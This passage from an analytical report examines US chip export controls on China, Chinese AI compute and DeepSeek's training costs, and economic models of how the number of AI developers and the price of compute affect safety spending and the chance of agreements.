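The H20 figure overstates the disadvantage for some uses. The chip reads from memory faster than an H100, which matters more than peak speed when a model is answering customers. For training, though, a Chinese developer that bought chips only through legal channels in 2024 paid two to three times as much as an American developer for the same computing speed.

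In the three-developer contest, a developer leaves once its costs reach twice its rivals'. Chinese developers did not leave, partly because they compete for home customers mostly with other Chinese companies, which face the same restrictions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. The export controls raise Chinese developers' costs relative to American developers', but they affect developers within China much more evenly.

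Renting chips abroad avoided most of the extra cost, since a Chinese company using a Malaysian data centre could pay about the same rent as anyone else. The same companies still did the training, but outside China. Renting also makes it harder for outsiders to know which chips Chinese developers used. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company of obtaining banned Nvidia hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The remote use would have been legal at the time. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, possibly in data centres outside China, but it doesn't describe the signs.

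Smuggling has been large enough to change the national totals. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and about as much as SpaceXAI was using. The range is wide, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, about four-fifths of the capacity OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. It also finds at least $11 billion of such trade in public statistics for 2026. That figure is less certain than the article suggests, because it is inferred from the high average price of servers in a customs category that also includes ordinary ones.

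The November rule has started to affect the rental route. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. They also point out that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

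### Why few H200s reached China

Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China had little effect for most of 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing list of licensed buyers and negligible deliveries. Beijing was holding back imports until August, when it began to approve them case by case. Even then, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

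*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved them. The stored chips alone would have increased China's end-2025 compute by about a third.

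Beijing turned away foreign chips that Chinese companies wanted. Its motive was to create demand for Chinese chips, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News. This refusal was itself a cost shock. By late 2026, part of China's compute shortage was Beijing's choice, so American rules don't explain the whole gap with the United States.

### Chinese accelerators

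Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates them without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch government has not allowed their manufacturer, ASML, to sell to China since 2019. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, has about 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together. Its 384-chip CloudMatrix system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but draws almost four times as much power.

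CloudMatrix therefore uses more than twice as much electricity per calculation. The extra electricity would add about 9 per cent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site, and larger power and cooling systems would add more. These added costs are small compared with the price of smuggled chips, and China has plenty of generating capacity.

The number of chips Huawei can make matters more. SemiAnalysis calculated that if SMIC used all of its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) a year. The bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the December 2024 controls had cut off foreign supplies and Chinese memory makers were only starting to produce it. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chips would use memory of its own design. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether SMIC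 could double its wafer output while Huawei used advanced packaging to make up for older manufacturing technology. No public count of Huawei's 2026 output is reliable enough to show how far Huawei has got. James says domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August, but with Nvidia delivering almost nothing, they could have done so with a small output.

### What DeepSeek's training bill includes

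DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a developer that overcame the controls by training more efficiently. Its technical report on the V3 model, released in December 2024, gives this calculation:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's training run for V3 used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. On a composite of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. DeepSeek then built R1, a model that reasons step by step, on top of V3. The 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 puts the additional training cost at $294,000, for a combined $5.87 million.

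The V3 report says its figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rent, although DeepSeek used its own chips, and buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. If the final run took 10 to 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute, the range Denain and Wu found at three other developers, the research behind V3 used $24 million to $56 million of compute at the same rent.

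DeepSeek also had hardware from before the controls. High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, when Chinese companies could still buy them freely. It bought its H800s legally in the year before the October 2023 rule banned them. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, but if they are right, its servers cost nearly 300 times as much as the published run.

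In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) compares the figure of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025–26, and concludes that DeepSeek did the job for a thousandth of the price. But the forecast was for larger models that nobody had yet trained. GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, is a fairer comparison. By Cottier and colleagues' method, GPT-4's run cost $40 million and V3's about $3 million, a thirteenfold reduction. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, costs would fall about fivefold in 21 months, and newer chips would account for part of the rest. DeepSeek was therefore ahead of the trend by a factor of perhaps two. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, though as a competitor he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

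DeepSeek's V3 was efficient. It has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, so it needs much less computation than a model that uses them all. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and communication of 16-bit ones. That suited the H800, a chip whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the controls. But Google and others had developed the technique of using only some parameters years before, and price competition within China also rewarded cheap models, so the controls were probably one of several reasons for V3's efficiency. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with more compute could use them too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

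### The Chinese models of 2026

Chinese developers built much larger models in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days later, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, who also lists DeepSeek's V4 as due to leave preview that month. Parameter counts are a poor guide to training cost, but models of this size are hard to train without large clusters of modern chips.

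British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability within a week of its release. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it finished a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 tasks built around recent flaws in a web browser's code, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with each model.

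### Compute, developers and lag

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts China's share of the world's compute at only about 5 per cent. Adding the median estimate of smuggling raises it to between 8 and 9 per cent at the end of 2025, and the low and high ends of the smuggling range give about 7 and 14 per cent. Even with smuggled chips included, the country's total was roughly equal to the compute that OpenAI alone used. These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rented abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers could use.

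The number of Chinese developers near the frontier has grown. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. None of the four models listed for 2023 is Chinese, but nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 are. Those nine come from five developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The timeline is one researcher's selection, and it leaves out Chinese companies that keep their best models closed. Some of the five would fail a strict threshold, such as a tenth the size of the largest American training run. But 01.AI is the only well-known exit, and several other developers joined in the same period. Z.ai has kept releasing models since the United States put it on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

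These developers are a few months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind in December, so Chinese developers led in open-weight models by about three months.

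The lag at release is the most favourable moment to measure. By 3 December, with no newer Chinese model, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, up from three in an earlier estimate.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks that models can complete.
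- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open models at hacking.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

The last comparison suggests that open models do somewhat better on tests whose questions their developers could have seen. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and counting them would lengthen all these lags. Mozilla's data suggests the opposite trend, with the length of tasks that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

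A lag of three to six months is much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If the best-equipped Chinese developer had 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a sixth of China's total, it was some 15 months behind OpenAI in compute, since OpenAI passed that level in the autumn of 2024. Chips rented abroad could explain part of the mismatch. Followers also need to do less research, because they can learn from published methods and the leaders' products. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. If much of the catching up depends on copying, chip controls can't do much to lengthen the lag, but Chinese developers would also find it hard to overtake the leaders.

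### Did the controls create a second supply chain?

By 2023, people in the industry were arguing that the controls had backfired. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) declared them a failure within a year, after Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC. The economic argument is that the controls protected Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia, whose software their engineers already knew. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling to China, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Buyers who can't get the better product will fund the development of the worse one, much as high memory prices after 1986 helped Samsung and Hyundai. If Huawei succeeds, developers anywhere could buy accelerators that Washington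 doesn't control.

The opposing argument is that China's second supply chain is small, and supplied only a few per cent of the world's compute. The ban on Nvidia's chips protects Huawei and raises demand for its chips, but the controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM limit how many it can make. So far the limit on supply has been the stronger effect, which has restricted how far the policy disperses chip production.

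IFP, an American think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and there were no smuggling. If the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Nvidia Blackwell chip, the ratio would be less than four. A B30A cluster would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips, so allowing the sales would remove nearly all of the cost shock and most of the limit on quantity.

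IFP's second case assumes that Beijing would let the chips in, but the H200s in Hong Kong suggest that it might not. Nvidia's past sales provide a rough check on the case. In 2023 the company said that China and other restricted markets had brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The low end of that range is about the same as the share in IFP's case, and more than twice what China held at the end of 2025.

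### China's plans before 2022

Beijing would have tried to replace American chips even without the October 2022 export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components by 2025. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers, and a year later China built the world's fastest machine with its own. Huawei launched the first Ascend training chip in 2019. By the summer of 2022, analysts had found SMIC making chips with features comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, which was by then four years old.

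The controls changed who bought from China's domestic chip supply chain, which already existed. Until 2022 the government was paying for domestic chips, while companies training AI models, such as High-Flyer, bought Nvidia's. American restrictions gave those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even when they were worse, because relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off is risky however low its prices are. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and on lithography machines had already started this shift, so it is hard to attribute the change to the 2022 rules alone.

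Without the controls, China would probably have had at least twice its present share of the world's compute. Its largest companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, would have owned most of China's compute, and their models might now match the American ones. Whether more developers would have been near the frontier is less clear, since cheap and plentiful chips would have let the richest companies outspend start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. The shortage may also have encouraged Chinese developers to release their weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide gives up less revenue by letting others run its model, and gains users it could not have reached.

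## Models of racing with fewer or more developers

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while paying far more for compute, so a cost shock can leave the number of developers unchanged and still change the gaps between them. Both matter for safety, because a developer with rivals close behind has an incentive to spend less time and compute on making its models safe. Several models of racing estimate how strong this incentive is, and in most of them extra rivals add to the risk. Their results differ on whether more expensive compute makes developers more careful, and on whether a long lead does.

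### Speed against caution

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 1.0, and beats a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.9. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent.

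How hard the teams race depends on two parameters. The first, µ, is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is small, cutting corners mainly decides the winner. The second, enmity (e), is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the other teams' choices. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, where s is the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. These two effects balance at s = µ/(e × n), so doubling the number of teams halves the safety level once it is below its maximum of 1.

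Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which everyone's capability is public. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with e = 1.

| What the teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
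| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Extra teams increase the risk of disaster because they make a close second more likely. But this result assumes that every team's capability is drawn at random, while a cost shock tends to remove the weakest developer. Losing the fifth-placed developer, for example, would not change the gap between the first two, so the winner would be just as reckless as before. Under this rule, a shock changes the winner's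 safety level only if it affects the leader or the runner-up.

### When compute has a price

Armstrong's teams can't buy capability, so a price shock has no place in their race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add a market for compute. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

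safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β are elasticities, so with β = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. The last exponent, θ, is the safety-performance tradeoff, or how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more compute on safety. θ can also be negative, for instance if customers will buy a self-driving car only when it is both capable and safe.

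"Safety" here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of not causing one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in the contest model of entry and exit. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer bears a cost if there is one.

Jensen and colleagues first model a price increase for two identical developers, which improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

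1. Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety depends on (compute for safety)^α ÷ (compute for performance)^(θβ).
2. When the price rises, developers buy less of both. If both purchases fall to a fraction c of their old level, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ).
3. Because c is below 1, that factor is above 1 only if θβ is greater than α.

With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If compute becomes 25 per cent more expensive and each developer's spending stays the same, each developer buys 20 per cent less compute for each use.

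| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | An 80% chance of avoiding disaster becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11% | 78.2% |
| 0.5 | −5% | 79.1% |
| 1 | none | 80% |
| 1.5 | +6% | 80.9% |
| 3 | +25% | 83.3% |

The table holds fixed how developers divide their compute. In the full model they change it, but the threshold is the same. A uniform shock of this size has little effect in either direction unless the tradeoff is steep.

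### Subsidies and exemptions

Selective prices can improve safety much more. If one developer pays little enough for compute, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to put its cheap compute into safety. This result depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a developer that gained from better performance even without rivals would keep using some of the compute to improve performance.

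A smaller subsidy can lower safety unless θ is low. The favoured developer spends part of its saving on improving performance, for the same reason that a uniform price cut lowers safety when θ is high. Its rival is still close enough to keep racing. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying intuitions from very large subsidies to moderate ones.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. One test gave a half-price deal to one of two developers, where one turned compute into performance twice as well as the other. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidizing the stronger one is worse than subsidizing the weaker, since a wider gap pushes the weaker developer to cut corners. If θ is high, subsidizing the stronger one is better because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner, though at the highest values no subsidy is best. If only the winner can cause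 a disaster, subsidizing the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

When two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. That developer reacts more strongly to competition, so a cost advantage leads it to take fewer risks, while its more cautious rival won't cut corners as much to keep up.

A tariff with exemptions is a price rise for everyone combined with a subsidy for whoever is exempt. The January 2026 duty largely spared frontier developers, so it had neither effect. The 25 per cent server tariff that officials have discussed would add about 15 per cent to the yearly cost of a large site, so an exempt developer would pay about 13 per cent less than its rivals. This discount is well short of half price and far too small to make rivals give up, so it falls in the range where a subsidy can do harm. The reported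 plan to let TSMC pass its allowances to Amazon, Google and Microsoft would directly favour Google DeepMind, already one of the strongest developers. In this model, helping a strong developer does less harm than helping a weaker one if θ is high, but more if θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster.

Export controls have created a much larger price difference, of up to 2.7 times. On price alone, that should have taken some pressure off American developers, but they also race each other at roughly equal prices, and a lead over China doesn't ease that pressure.

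### What anyone knows about the exponents

The sign of all these effects depends on α, β and θ, and the evidence on them is thin, though it is strongest for β. Experiments on neural networks have repeatedly found that performance improves as a power of compute, which is why Jensen and colleagues chose that form. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time people need for them. They derive that a constant growth rate in compute must go with a constant growth rate in this length. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their exponent includes algorithmic progress as well as the direct effect of compute, because they treat compute spending as a source of better algorithms.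 They also assume that AI cannot keep improving itself without more compute.

Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about α beyond a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with their number of parameters. If safety and performance respond to compute in the same way, α equals β and the threshold for θ is 1. But the number of parameters isn't the same as compute, and a chatbot that refuses harmful requests is very different from an AI system that reliably avoids catastrophe.

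Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ, but they think a steep tradeoff is probably more likely, which would mean that higher prices help. The equation is about the odds of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so nobody can measure them directly. The pressure that all these models assume has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. It also finds limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

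### Removing a developer

Jensen and colleagues mostly analyse two developers, and neither can enter or leave the race, so their results can't show what happens when a shock removes a developer. They solved the model numerically at a sample of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at every one, rather than proving it mathematically.

If any developer can cause a disaster and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, the chance that none occurs is 73 per cent with three developers and 81 per cent with two. The remaining developers would also change their behaviour if one dropped out, and later models differ on how much.

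In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, and the risk of catastrophe from AGI rises. When each firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at a critical number of firms. The authors explain in UChicago Harris (2026) that a market with few firms can become safer when each has more compute, because developers can then put resources into safety as well as capability.

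A cost shock may therefore both lower and raise risk. It lowers risk if it drives firms out, but it also leaves the survivors able to afford less compute, which raises risk if only a few remain. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A shock that drives out a firm reduces the number of competitors, but it supports the survivors only if they take over that firm's chips.

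Fear of disaster won't by itself reduce the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in a crowded market keep racing even when they expect AGI to be bad for them. A catastrophe would harm them whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on advancing capabilities. Going faster improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. Slowing down lowers a risk that all developers share, but each counts only its own part of that benefit. Both effects push developers to go faster, and both grow stronger with more rivals. The model keeps each developer's compute the same when the number of developers changes,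 as if a departing developer's chips went unused.

| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, losing one of three developers cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, but losing one of five, the present number in the United States, changes nothing. The remaining four already put every chip they can into research. The levels in the table are illustrative because Gan fitted the model to a scenario in which three developers spend half their compute on research and run a 75 per cent risk. The pattern also depends on the assumption that the number of developers does not affect the industry's total risk at a given speed. If each developer adds its own fixed risk, research can slow as more join, although total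 risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

Gan's model takes the number of developers as an input. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms choose to enter and compare those choices with the ones that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Firms may race to release AI too early, which is more likely when they use similar technology. There may also be too little entry, because each firm waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. A cost shock that delayed newcomers would probably ease the first problem and worsen the second.

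### Slowing the leader

A shock can also slow the leader without forcing any developer out of the race. Long-term contracts protected the largest developers from much of the 2025–26 shortage, but a server tariff that applied only to American sites, or the loss of a very large cluster, could hurt the leader most.

Under Armstrong's rule, a smaller lead makes disaster more likely. If e = 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The rule assumes that the second team has no reason to cut corners further once the leader's caution matches its lead, so it leaves out any change in the second team's behaviour.

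Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a race experiment with 338 participants. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but increased their risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. This suggests that a narrower lead would make the leader less careful and the follower more careful.

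The effect of position is weak, however. It is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, and the findings on position came from exploratory analysis. A rival's previous move mattered more. The odds that a player chose unsafe development nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so. A shock that pushed one developer into cutting corners could therefore lead others to do the same, if companies behave like volunteers in a short game.

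*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which a narrow lead can make it easier to slow down. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed below the firms' maximum. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The leader can pause until its rival catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the lead is narrow, the rival catches up sooner and the leader gives up less by pausing. But if the rival would keep racing after catching up, pausing only forfeits the lead. In one numerical example, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing throughout.

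Whether the firms can race or pace each other depends on the rate of disaster once capabilities are ahead of safety. If it is low, they can only race. If it is high, they can pace each other but not race forever. In between, either can happen. A hardware shock changes the boundaries between these cases. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster rate is constant. Suppose the firms' top speed is 1, safety's speed is 0.5, and a unit of capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Permanent pacing then needs a disaster rate of at least (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a shortage cuts top speed to 0.8 without slowing safety research, the minimum falls to 0.3. At a disaster rate of 0.4, the firms could only race before the shortage but could pace each other during it.

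The firms could also keep racing, since both outcomes are possible at that rate. The calculation treats the shortage as permanent, and firms that expected it to end soon would have less reason to hold back. Once top speed returned to 1, pacing would no longer be possible. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms keep new models private for longer, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

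If a shock stopped one developer's research almost completely, its rivals might slow down too, but only partly. In Gan's model with three developers, when one cuts its capability research to nearly nothing, the other two reduce the share of compute they spend on it from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is close to the 53 per cent risk in a race with only two developers.

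### Catching up when supply returns

How long a slowed leader stays ahead depends on where the follower's progress comes from. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. The second source dries up as the gap closes. A follower six months behind that gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader therefore needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With own research at a constant speed a, a gap of G, and a share δ of the gap absorbed each month, the catch-up time is

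ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

If the catch-up time is twelve months and the lead is six months, δ is about 0.13 and δG/a is about 3.9. A shock that halves the gap shortens the catch-up time to about eight months, so the leader loses a third of its margin.

Growing compute shortens the catch-up time further. If both sides stop advancing while chips keep accumulating, a follower that restarts after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years needs 5.7. Unlike a voluntary pause, a hardware shortage also slows the follower's accumulation of chips. In the same calibration, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the original twelve months to 13.3. The leader's benefit is temporary, and it disappears quickly if the follower can buy chips freely when supply recovers. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and relying only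 on its own research, would need 4.4 months to catch up.

The recovery could be more dangerous for everyone than the shortage. Suppose a shortage holds the largest site at the same size for twelve months, and enough chips then arrive to restore the old trend within six. At the recent rate of one doubling every seven months, the trend would have grown almost sixfold over those eighteen months, so compute would have to double about every ten weeks during the recovery to catch up. Developers would have a third of the usual time to test what each doubling produced. The real rebound would probably be slower, because new memory plants won't all open at once. Jensen's threshold also applies in reverse, so if higher prices make developers safer, falling prices undo the gain.

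Safety knowledge gained during the shortage would remain after it ended. In Gan's calibration, each month of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 8 per cent, and a year cuts it by almost two-thirds. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, so a developer that halved the share of compute it gave to safety would learn only about 15 per cent more slowly. The value of a slowdown depends on these assumptions. Without any safety learning, slower development increases the risk in this model, because dangerous systems stay in use longer before the period ends.

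## What concentration and dispersion do to agreements and oversight

In the racing models, each developer decides more or less alone how careful to be. But developers and governments can also agree on limits and check that others keep to them. A cost shock changes how many parties have to agree, how many companies a regulator has to watch and how many countries inspectors need access to. Having fewer of each makes agreement and oversight easier but leaves more power with the companies and governments that remain.

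### Rival sellers in the laboratory

Economists have studied how group size affects cooperation by paying volunteers to act as competing companies. The best-known comparison, *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), put volunteers in fixed groups of two, three, four or five sellers for 25 rounds. In each round, every seller chose how much to produce without discussing it with the others. Each unit cost 1 to make, and all units sold at a price of 100 minus the group's total output.

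A group of sellers earns the most if it produces 49.5 units in total and splits the profit. Any one seller can then earn more by producing extra, because the others bear part of the fall in price. If each seller maximises its own profit given what the others produce, n sellers produce 99n/(n + 1) units in total, which economists call the Cournot–Nash level.

| Sellers | Output if they cooperate | Cournot–Nash output | What happened |
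|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5 | 66.0 | Some pairs cooperated |
| 3 | 49.5 | 74.3 | Output was close to the Cournot–Nash level |
| 4 | 49.5 | 79.2 | No group cooperated |
| 5 | 49.5 | 82.5 | No group cooperated |

Some of the larger groups came close to 99 units, the point at which nobody makes a profit.

The incentives explain only part of this pattern. Full cooperation raises each seller's profit above the Cournot–Nash level by 12.5 per cent in a pair and 56 per cent in a group of four, so the larger group has more to gain. Cheating on cooperative partners raises a seller's profit by the same percentages again, so the temptation is also greater. If sellers punished a cheat by never cooperating again, a pair could cooperate as long as each valued the next round at 53 per cent or more of the present one. A group of four would need 61 per cent, which is a small difference for such a sharp fall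 in cooperation. Punishment is probably also harder to target in a larger group, because a seller can punish a cheat only by producing more, which hurts the cooperative sellers too.

More time doesn't seem to help groups of four cooperate. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran a similar game for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly became more cooperative, as in an earlier study, but no group of four cooperated permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) reviews other experiments and finds mostly the same pattern when sellers can't communicate. The evidence is weaker for people with business experience. In one study, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

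In an AI race, producing more corresponds to developing faster, and holding back corresponds to slowing down for safety. The comparison is loose. AI developers can talk to each other, which the volunteers mostly couldn't. Developers also differ greatly in size, so a large developer's defection matters more than a small one's. They can keep a new model private for months, while sellers in the experiments learn of a rival's extra output at the end of the round. A careless developer might also cause a disaster that hurts everyone, whereas a seller who overproduces loses some money.

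The volunteers who cooperated did so by raising prices at their customers' expense, which competition law forbids. A small group of developers might find it easier to agree on testing, but also to agree on high prices or lobby together for weak rules.

If the pattern carries over, losing one of the five leading American developers would do little for cooperation, because four is still many. The group grows to about ten if it includes the Chinese developers that are a few months behind. A deal between Washington and Beijing, by contrast, has only two parties, however many companies each regulates, and each government can punish its own companies for breaking it.

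### The White House accord

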